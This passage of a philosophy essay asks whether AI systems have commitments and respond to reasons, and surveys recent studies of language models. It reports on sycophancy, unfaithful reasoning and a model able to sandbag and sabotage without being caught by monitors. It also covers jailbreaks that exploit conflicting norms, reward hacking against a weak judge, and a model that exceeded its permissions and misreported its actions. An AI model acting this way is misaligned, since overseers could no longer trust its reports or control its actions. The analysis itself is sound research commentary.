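Constraints can be temporary, like hunger or a misleading message in a model's context window. Testers don't need to know how a constraint works internally. They can starve someone and count the extra mistakes without measuring hormones. But a change matters only if it makes the task harder or easier. This is how Fleig-Goldstein distinguishes meta-reflection from robustness, which in engineering means maintaining performance when conditions vary. A student who does equally well on blue and white paper hasn't had to adapt, but one who does equally well with 15 minutes less has. Steady performance can hide extra effort, so when performance doesn't change, testers should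 look for signs of that effort, such as a change of tactics or a longer computing time.

Fleig-Goldstein claims that meta-reflection towards a goal is both necessary and sufficient for a normative commitment to it. It is sufficient, he argues, because commitment means persisting through setbacks and improving when one can, and a system with this capacity does both. It is necessary because a system that gives up as soon as conditions change is "but a fair-weather friend". He adds that the capacity explains how intentions can play the role Bratman gave them. A plan lasts only if the planner can adapt to obstacles, and becomes more detailed only if the planner can use opportunities.

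The hardest part of the test in practice is identifying the best strategy. The table above lists every strategy open to the imaginary program, but nobody has such a list for a person or a language model. Fleig-Goldstein suggests comparing systems with similar constraints. If one does better, that shows the other could improve. But if they do equally well, both may still fall short of the best strategy.

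### Breaking points

Commitments vary in strength, which Fleig-Goldstein measures by the constraints under which the system stops doing its best. We can call these constraints the commitment's breaking points. The table shows five people who say they are vegans, in three situations where the only food available contains meat.

| Person | The host will be offended | Very hungry, with no other food on sale | Starving on a desert island | Breaking points |
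|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | Eats | Eats | Eats | {offence, hunger, starvation} |
| Beth | Refuses | Eats | Eats | {hunger, starvation} |
| Carl | Eats | Refuses | Eats | {offence, starvation} |
| Dina | Refuses | Refuses | Eats | {starvation} |
| Emil | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | { } |

One commitment is stronger than another if the weaker one has all the same breaking points and at least one more. Dina's commitment is stronger than Beth's because Dina gives in only to starvation, while Beth also gives in to hunger. Dina's is also stronger than Carl's and Amir's. Emil's is the strongest because he has no breaking points. Beth's and Carl's commitments can't be ranked, because Beth gives in to hunger but not to a host's feelings, and Carl does the reverse. Counting breaking points wouldn't help, since we have no general way to compare hunger with embarrassment. Mathematicians call a ranking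 in which some pairs have no order a partial order.

The ranking also depends on which situations the tester tries. If nobody had put Dina and Emil on an island, their commitments would look equally strong.

A more serious problem is that the measure mixes dedication with skill. Suppose someone gives Ines a phone that can scan barcodes for animal products, and she never learns to use it. She will make avoidable mistakes, so she is no longer resource-rational, and her commitment has a breaking point that a more technically minded vegan's lacks. But being bad with phones doesn't make her less committed. Fleig-Goldstein could say that her difficulty with phones is excusable, but he would then need a way to distinguish breaking points that show weak commitment from those that show poor skills.

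### Two people on an island

People can act the same way while holding different commitments. Suppose Hana and Igor are starving on an island and both eat meat. Hana thinks eating meat is wrong even when she is starving. Igor thinks the norm against eating animals has an exception for survival. Fleig-Goldstein describes someone like Hana as having a bounded commitment to a norm without exceptions, and someone like Igor as having an unbounded commitment to a norm with an exception.

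He wants to rely on behaviour, so he can't tell Hana and Igor apart by what they say. He argues that they would respond differently to a change in their constraints. Something besides hunger must be keeping Hana from refusing the meat, perhaps an inability to control her feelings under extreme stress. If she took a drug that increased her determination, she might refuse it. Igor would carry on eating, because he had nothing to improve by his own standard.

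Fleig-Goldstein also suggests showing them documentaries about veganism, but this is a poor test. A documentary might convince Igor that his exception was wrong, and he would then refuse the meat because he had changed his mind, not because he had become more determined. The drug is a better test if it strengthens people's resolve without changing their opinions. But it seems to distinguish Hana from Igor only if the tester already has some other evidence of their beliefs, since otherwise the tester couldn't know that the drug had left those beliefs unchanged.

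### Which failures should people excuse?

Everyone's commitments have breaking points, so being a responsible agent can't require never failing. Fleig-Goldstein sorts failures into three classes according to the constraints that cause them. The table applies this classification to a driver who misses a new speed limit.

| Class of constraint | Cause of the driver's failure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
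| Excusable | She was avoiding a car that was overtaking her dangerously | She did wrong but isn't to blame |
| Forgivable | She was upset about something at work | She is to blame and deserves a fine, but can keep her licence |
| Competence-undermining | She was drunk, and has done the same thing repeatedly | She isn't competent to drive and loses her licence |

Fleig-Goldstein sorts constraints roughly by how far an agent can change them. A constraint is excusable if the agent couldn't reasonably be expected to overcome it, as when someone with an ordinary memory forgets something. It is forgivable if she could, though perhaps not immediately. It undermines her competence if she can't improve enough for others to rely on her. Fleig-Goldstein admits that these lines are hard to draw and may partly reflect social convention. They may also vary with the job. Nobody would accept a pocket calculator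 that got one answer in a hundred wrong, but a language model with the same error rate might be acceptable for some purposes.

This scheme has no place for people who are competent but whose conduct is beyond forgiveness. Fleig-Goldstein accepts this, and thinks that someone who persistently fails to adjust lacks a capacity, so society may lock that person up to protect others but not because the person deserves it. His own method gives a reason to doubt that such people lack a capacity. Suppose we park a police car outside the bar where a habitual drunk driver drinks, and he takes a taxi home. He can evidently adjust when he wants to, so it seems wrong to call him incapable. Most people would say that he is competent and doesn't care enough about other people's safety.

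### Limited and alien commitments

Fleig-Goldstein applies his test to language models mostly by changing what is in their context window, since a misleading message can make a task harder. In his main example, a user asks for the sum of 3 and 3. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, would answer 6, but if the user then said that the answer was 7, it would often apologise and agree. GPT-4, released in 2023, kept to 6. Fleig-Goldstein takes this as a sign that GPT-4 had a real but bounded commitment to norms of rationality, because it stopped deferring to the user when deference conflicted with arithmetic.

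The example needs a control, because a program that ignored all corrections would also keep answering 6. That program would also repeat its answer when it had made a real mistake. To show that GPT-4 was adapting, a tester would have to give it both correct and false objections and see whether it accepted only the correct ones.

Fleig-Goldstein also gives an example of failure. Around 2024, when someone asked an image generator for a room with no elephant, the picture often contained one. If the user complained, the system might apologise and produce another elephant. Fleig-Goldstein thinks that a single mistake tells us little, since a committed agent can make mistakes, but that an inability to correct it, however often someone points it out, is much stronger evidence against a commitment. He notes that newer systems handle this request better but have similar problems elsewhere.

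In his view, training by reward doesn't rule out commitment. Dogs also learn through rewards, and a dog that resists strong temptation to take food from the table has some commitment not to take it. He thinks dogs aren't moral agents because their commitments are too weak, not because they learned them through rewards.

Fleig-Goldstein calls the commitments of AI systems alien because their breaking points differ so much from ours. A change to a picture that no human would notice can make an image classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. Language models have overlooked information because it was in the middle of a long text, and have done worse at a task when it was part of a bigger one. People have long experience of drivers who fall asleep or send text messages, and know roughly how to respond, but Fleig-Goldstein concludes that people will have to decide afresh which failures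 to forgive in machines.

### Toasters, streams and addicts

Fleig-Goldstein's standard for commitment is easy to meet. He says that a toaster would be committed to toasting bread if it could still toast when someone unplugged it, fetched bread when it was empty and ordered more online when there was none in the house. Hofweber and colleagues, by contrast, use an ordinary toaster as their example of something to which norms of rationality don't apply. Fleig-Goldstein is even willing to say that a stream has a weak commitment because it finds a new route downhill when someone blocks its path. He compares this to calling a rock sensitive to temperature, which is harmless as long as we remember how much more complex human senses are. In his view, commitments come in degrees, and only systems with strong commitments to norms such as those of ethics or rationality are candidates for responsibility.

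But it isn't clear that the stream's commitment is weak by Fleig-Goldstein's own measure. If we dam the stream, the water rises until it flows over or round the dam. If we freeze it, it stops, but nothing frozen solid could flow. The water always does as well as water could in the circumstances, so the stream seems to have no breaking points, which would make its commitment absolute. Fleig-Goldstein can reply that flowing downhill is a very limited goal. But a commitment is something an agent can fail to live up to, and there is nothing the stream ought to have done but didn't.

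The stream also has the goal only because a tester chose it. Fleig-Goldstein lets testers choose the goal so that they needn't guess what a system's real goal is. But the same behaviour can serve many goals. Suppose a robot recycles diligently so that people will trust it, and it plans to deceive them later. He says it has a bounded commitment to recycling, as part of a larger commitment to deceiving people. Describing the robot this way may help us predict what it will do, but it doesn't tell us whether to praise it for recycling. And a tester who never suspected the larger goal wouldn't think to check whether the recycling stopped once people trusted the robot.

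Tom, who avoids animal products because he dislikes their taste, is a problem for the sufficiency claim. He finds another restaurant that serves things he likes when his usual one closes, and he uses a better cookbook when someone gives him one. He therefore has some meta-reflective capacity to avoid animal products. A tester could distinguish him from Ines by numbing his tongue, since he would then eat the stew and she wouldn't. But this would only show that their commitments fail under different conditions, and Tom was meant to be an example of someone who has no such commitment.

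Bilgrami's argument that commitments aren't dispositions raises a similar problem. Fleig-Goldstein accepts the argument, yet meta-reflection itself looks like a complicated disposition, because it concerns what a system would do if its constraints changed. He replies that he claims only that meta-reflection and commitment always occur together, and doesn't say what a commitment is. In the same way, he argues, a memory test can show that someone has a good memory without showing what memory consists in.

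This answer is consistent, but it depends on whether the two occur together. A heroin addict may be resourceful. If his dealer is arrested he finds another, if he loses his job he borrows money, and if the price falls he takes advantage of it. He shows persistence and improvement over a wide range of constraints, so by the sufficiency claim he is strongly committed to taking heroin. But he may wish he didn't want it and, as Bilgrami noted, he doesn't regard a day without it as a failure. Fleig-Goldstein allows commitments to any end, so he could accept that the addict is committed. He would then be using "commitment" to mean determined pursuit, and we would still need to know whether the addict, or a machine like him, regards anything as what it *ought* to do.

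The necessity claim is more plausible. Bilgrami requires a committed person to be ready to try to do better, and someone who never improved when improving became easier would hardly be ready to try. But "optimal" is too strong, because people often fall short of the best strategy for things they care about deeply. Requiring that they usually adapt sensibly would be enough.

### Does the observation prove the commitment?

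Fleig-Goldstein considers the objection that a committed agent must also admit its failures. He agrees that language models often fail to apologise when they should, and he isn't sure that more meta-reflection would fix this. But he thinks that apologies prove little by themselves. Developers can train a model to apologise constantly, and research suggests that dogs give a "guilty look" to appease an owner they expect to scold them, since they do it even when they have done nothing wrong. He argues that a sincere apology requires recognising an error as an error, and that this takes meta-reflection. This shows at most that sincere apologisers need the capacity for meta-reflection, which the toaster could have without having anything to apologise for.

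He also claims that his test offers unusual certainty. If a robot says that it is committed to protecting people, this is only evidence, since the robot may be lying. But if a tester observes meta-reflection, he says, the presence of a bounded commitment follows deductively. His reasoning is:

1. This system showed meta-reflection towards a goal under certain changes.
2. Meta-reflection towards a goal is sufficient for a commitment to it.
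3. So this system has a commitment to that goal, at least within those bounds.

The conclusion follows, but it can't be more certain than the premises. Someone who thinks that Tom and the addict are counterexamples to premise 2 will not accept it, however carefully the tester observed them. Premise 1 also goes beyond what we observe. A hungry man who refuses a sausage may have done so because it smelled off, or because he had just seen a salad. To credit him with a *capacity* to refuse, we have to infer that he would have done the same on similar occasions, and further observations could show that he wouldn't.

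Fleig-Goldstein's experiments would still be worth doing, because they can expose a norm that a system follows only when convenient. But they mostly change how hard it is to reach a goal, whereas the tests of reasons-responsiveness change the reasons for pursuing it. Emil never eats meat, however hungry he is. Suppose he would also refuse cheese made without any animals, and let his daughter die rather than give her a medicine containing gelatine. Nothing would make him give up his diet, but he wouldn't be responding to the reasons for it. Ines, who does respond to them, would buy the cheese and give her daughter the medicine.

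## What do tests of current language models show?

Researchers can change one detail of a case and ask a language model about it again, without the model remembering the first version. We could only imagine doing this with Emil and Ines. Several groups ran such experiments in 2025 and 2026. Each experiment tests only one or two of the conditions for responding to reasons, and many use small models, which are cheap to run and easy to examine internally. Their results may not carry over to the largest models.

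### Relevant and irrelevant details

A receptive agent changes its verdict when a morally relevant feature of a case changes, but not when an irrelevant one does. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) collected 60 pleasant, neutral or unpleasant short stories and pictures to test how models handle irrelevant features. A model might read about a foul smell and then choose whether to help or ignore a hit-and-run victim. In clear-cut cases like this, unpleasant stories lowered Llama 3.2 3B's probability of following the moral rule by more than 30 percentage points on average.

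This is a bad failure, but the smell doesn't fully explain it. This model also did worse after pleasant stories, and no model did much more than 10 points worse after unpleasant stories than after neutral ones. Putting any story before the question seems to have caused much of the drop. Three of the four models had only 3 or 4 billion parameters, and in these cases all of them had to answer within three tokens, which left no room for reasoning. The fourth, GPT-4.1, was larger, and the stories had no statistically significant effect on its judgements of other people's everyday actions.

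Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, gave newer models more time to think. They added some of the same stories, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat to 1,000 short moral cases. Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, listed the morally relevant features of each version. The researchers compared the lists using an embedding, which turns a text into numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A score of 1 means that two lists match perfectly. Lists for the clean and cluttered versions of a case scored between 0.80 and 0.86 on average, whereas lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69. A much weaker model's lists often scored no higher than lists for unrelated cases, which shows that the measure can detect failures.

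However, an average can hide the loss of an important feature. Suppose a model lists ten features, and after someone adds irrelevant details to the case, nine reappear with a similarity of 0.9 while the closest match for the tenth scores 0.5. The average is still 0.86, as high as any model's, even if the tenth feature should have decided the case. A model might also list a feature but fail to act on it, for example by noting a guest's nut allergy and still recommending satay with peanut sauce.

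Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, studied features that people tend to respond to. They gave 22 models up to 302 dilemmas in which one option broke a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. In other versions, they spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with family. Each model answered each version 60 times. Nearly all the models became more likely to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points.

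The researchers also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the cases. People shifted most, by 12.2 points, when the victims were family, and least, by 8.3 points, when the benefits were spelled out. The benefits had the strongest effect on most models. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic tended to shift less than their predecessors, while newer open-weight models tended to shift more.

Whether a shift is a response to a reason depends on what changed. Many people think it matters whether the hostages are one's own family. But mentioning the hostages' screams may not add a reason, since hostages are presumably terrified either way and the researchers tried to keep the outcomes the same in every version. Some of the models may therefore have responded to emphasis rather than a new reason. A better experiment would add relevant and irrelevant sentences of the same length to the same cases and compare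 their effects.

Some evidence about receptivity comes from inside the models. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) examined 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and found that they used the same pathway for moral verdicts as for other judgements of good and bad. This is compatible with receptivity, since seeing what counts against something may be a general skill. But a receptive agent should notice a moral problem even when nobody has used the word "morally". Most of the internal features that seemed to be about morality responded mainly to a moral word at the end of the prompt, and much less to the case described. The models did carry some information about the moral standard when nobody had asked for it, though removing it lowered their moral verdicts only a little.

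### Holding firm and giving way

As with GPT-4's sum, a model's refusal to back down is weak evidence that it responds to reasons unless it also gives way to good objections. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight models for both behaviours. When a model's answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. When the answer was wrong, the user presented the same evidence for the right one either as a reference note or as an opinion ("I think ..."). The table shows averages over four sets of questions, on common misconceptions, obscure facts, fact-checking and mathematics.

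| Model | Right answers dropped under groundless pressure | Wrong answers corrected after a reference note | Wrong answers corrected when the user gave the same evidence as an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

The two Llama models gave up most of their right answers for no reason. Qwen3 8B was much more selective about changing its answers. All four models corrected fewer mistakes when the evidence was presented as the user's opinion than when it was presented as a reference note. This can be sensible for an obscure fact, because a reference note may be more reliable than a user's memory. It makes less sense in mathematics, where the evidence was a worked solution that anyone could check. Gemma corrected 75.9 per cent of its mathematical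 mistakes when the solution came in a note, but only 51.9 per cent when the user offered the same solution as an opinion.

Ma and colleagues then trained the models to resist groundless pressure. On the fact-checking questions, Llama 3.1 8B became 32.9 percentage points less likely to give up a right answer, but also about 50 points less likely to correct a wrong one when it saw evidence. Training the models both to resist groundless pressure and to correct their answers in response to evidence reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it.

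Results like these also depend on how much a model can write before it settles on an answer. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) tested four open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. After each answer, the user said, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The next table shows the results for Qwen3 4B on 1,000 general-knowledge questions, about 66 per cent of which it initially answered correctly.

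| Maximum length of reply | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |

Lee explains the last column with a simple formula. If a is the share of questions the model first gets right, c the share of wrong answers it corrects and k the share of right answers it drops, then:

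change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

With long replies, this gives 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136, or about 0.057. At the same rates, the challenge would do more harm than good if the model initially answered more than c/(c + k), or about 76 per cent, of the questions correctly.

Since the user offered no evidence, the model must have corrected its mistakes by thinking again, much as Ines might reread a packet because a friend looked doubtful. This is useful, but the model also abandoned 11.3 per cent of the right answers to which it had given a probability of at least 90 per cent. Lee could infer little from a model's polite words about what it would do. OLMo-2 7B opened 80 per cent of its replies with a phrase such as "You're right", but abandoned only 19.7 per cent of its right answers.

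Larger models have the same difficulty. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each prompt suggested an answer to a multiple-choice question and attributed it either to the user or to a trustworthy source such as a textbook. In one comparison, the model had previously got half the questions wrong, and for these the suggested answer was correct. Opus 5 adopted 21 per cent of the user's suggestions and 27 per cent of the trustworthy source's, while Sonnet 5 adopted 78 and 98 per cent. Opus 5 would look much better than Sonnet 5 on a test of groundless pressure alone, but it rejected suggestions from trustworthy sources almost as often as those from users. Sonnet 5 distinguished between the two more, but it still adopted most of the users' suggestions.

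Flattery doesn't seem to explain much of this. The models deferred to the user about as often when the prompt said only an independent grader would see the answer. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy, as they should. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the models treat what users say as evidence but give it too much weight.

To test whether the good and bad kinds of deference had a common cause, researchers identified 1,000 parameters that supported deference to users in each of two smaller models and set them to zero. The models then deferred less to users, but they were also less willing to accept correct answers from reliable sources. Their general abilities hardly changed. At least in these models, then, the same parameters help produce both kinds of deference.

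These experiments mainly test how models respond to testimony. The fact that a textbook gives an answer is a good reason to believe it, but a model can follow the textbook without seeing why the answer is right. Ma and colleagues' worked solutions come closer to testing whether a model responds to an argument, but nobody has given them to the newest models in the same way.

Even simple pressure can work. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) studied models that handle images as well as text, and found that a bare statement affected their reasoning more than an appeal to authority did. The bare statement led to sycophantic reasoning in 31.49 per cent of cases for Gemini 3 Flash Preview and 78.88 per cent for GPT-5.4 Mini.

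### Do models give their real reasons?

If a model changes its answer because of a user's hunch, its written reasoning may not mention the hunch. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested for this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint and looked at cases where the hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39 per cent. In the rest, the reasoning supported the new answer but left out the hint that had led to it. These models are now old, so the percentages aren't a guide to current ones.

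Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which three models trained to reason at length were much more faithful than ordinary models, though the comparison used only one kind of hint. Models can also be unfaithful without a planted hint. A model might answer yes both to "Is this river longer than that one?" and to the same question with the rivers swapped, and give plausible reasons each time. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for such contradictions in ordinary tests and found that reasoning models did better but weren't entirely faithful.

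People also give reasons that had nothing to do with what they did, so an unfaithful explanation doesn't prove that a model has no reasons, though it does make any real ones harder to find.

A related property is monitorability, which is roughly how well an observer can tell what a model is doing from its written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's fuller report on the model, which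 calls the decrease "substantial".

These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to hide what it was doing. They show that Astra can conceal its reasons, not that it usually does. OpenAI also says Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions, and reports finding no sign of secret messages in ordinary-looking text. It still wants ways of auditing models that don't depend on reading their reasoning.

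The models' design could make this more urgent. Astra reportedly uses a "looped" design, which passes information through the same layers of the network several times before producing the next token. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

### When norms conflict

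Developers usually train language models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these norms can conflict. In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025), the philosopher Raphaël Millière argues that jailbreaks exploit such conflicts. Someone might present a dangerous request as a safety lesson, so that refusing seems unhelpful. People face similar manipulation, but they can often notice the conflict, think about it and work out which norm matters more in the circumstances. Millière thinks training has given language models only shallow dispositions to behave well, not a robust capacity for this kind of deliberation. He argues that the reasoning models available when he wrote hadn't solved the problem.

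His argument implies that clever framing will keep defeating models' good behaviour, because the models can't deliberate about norms. The newest evidence counts somewhat against that prediction. OpenAI says that Astra is significantly more resistant to jailbreaks than Sol, including in longer exchanges. It also says that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely while refusing fewer harmless ones. If Astra had only learned to refuse more often, it would probably refuse more harmless requests too.

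But this doesn't refute Millière's explanation, because training on more examples of both kinds of request could produce the same improvement without any deliberation. The overview gives no success rates for jailbreaks, and part of OpenAI's testing checked that Astra resisted attacks the company already knew about. A fairer test would use conflicts that training hadn't covered, and would change the relevant facts to see whether the model's choice changed with them.

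Sauter and Schirmer's results give Millière some support. The models that kept most strictly to moral rules in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others when the wording changed. So we can't infer from a model's strictness in familiar cases that it will stay strict when someone describes the conflict differently. But some of the shifts may have been responses to good reasons.

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, studied how models change their minds about moral conflicts. They gave eight models 78 dilemmas, such as whether to break a promise to prevent serious harm, and asked for an answer on a seven-point scale. They then presented an argument for a different position on the scale. When that position was one or two points from a model's first answer, the models moved 30 to 50 per cent of the way towards it on average. When it was four or more points away, they moved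 only 7 to 24 per cent.

Taking into account Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings of how persuasive and clear the arguments were changed the effect of distance by at most 19 per cent, so worse arguments for distant positions don't fully explain it. Resisting distant views can be reasonable, since it should take more to turn strong approval into strong disapproval than to weaken it. The effects of who held a view are harder to justify. The models tended to give more weight to a position when the prompt falsely described it as their own earlier answer. In group discussions, the more capable models resisted a majority but gave in when everyone else disagreed with them, though having one ally shouldn't matter that much unless the ally has a good argument.

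In the experiment with Wang and Koch's dilemmas, the models' views depended partly on things that weren't reasons for or against the act in question. The dilemmas have no agreed answers, so the experiment can't show whether the models ended up with better views.

### Owning up

For Bilgrami, a committed person is ready to accept criticism and to try to do better. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train something like the readiness to accept criticism. The company trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow its main answer with a "confession" when asked. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed them and mentions any doubts. Another model rewards the confession only for honesty, and its content doesn't affect the reward for the main answer.

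In OpenAI's example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" and "(18)" after the sentences, but the counts were wrong. In its confession, it wrote that it hadn't met the requirement.

OpenAI tested the model on tasks meant to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4 per cent of cases. This seems to be a share of all answers, not of breaches, so we can't work out from it how often a breach went unconfessed. The rate would be 11 per cent if the model broke its instructions in 40 of every 100 answers, but 44 per cent if it broke them in only 10. According to OpenAI, most of the unconfessed breaches were honest mistakes, caused for example by ambiguous instructions.

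In another experiment, OpenAI trained a model using a weak judge it could fool. The model learned to get high scores for bad answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all its failures. Confessions also worked when the model had written no reasoning before its answer, which could make them useful if written reasoning becomes harder to read.

The model can evidently identify many of its own breaches, an ability an agent needs to correct them. But the training deliberately separates admitting a failure from avoiding the next one, and OpenAI says that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it. A model that always confessed but never improved wouldn't meet Bilgrami's condition, which requires a readiness to do better. Researchers could test for that readiness by giving the model its own confession and checking whether it repaired the answer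 and then avoided the same mistake in a new task.

### Staying within limits

An assistant that works alone for hours has to keep to the task its user authorised, even when going further would help it finish. OpenAI reported progress on this with GPT-6 Astra, which received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks.

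*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI abandoned plans to release the model in October because it hadn't met the company's standards in internal tests. The model tended to exceed its permissions without checking first, and it didn't always report its actions accurately. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (The Free Press Journal) says that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. It adds that the Wall Street Journal's report didn't identify the evaluations. Without the evaluations or their error rates, nobody outside the company can judge how often the model overstepped or how strongly the circumstances encouraged it to.

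According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra had also become less inclined to give up when a task became hard. Fleig-Goldstein treats persistence through difficulties as a mark of commitment. If the reports are right, the model became more persistent in its tasks but failed to meet the standard for respecting their limits. Testing only whether it kept going as tasks got harder would not have revealed that failure.

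The tests also do not show whether the model failed to recognise that it lacked permission (a failure of receptivity) or recognised this and carried on (a failure of reactivity). Researchers could begin to distinguish these by asking the model, in a separate run, whether it was allowed to take the step. If it reliably answered no but took the step when working on the task, a failure of reactivity would be more likely.

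The inaccurate reports don't settle the matter either. If a person left a forbidden step out of her account of the day's work, we would suspect that she knew it was forbidden. A model might leave out such a step for that reason, or because training had rewarded reports that made the work look successful.
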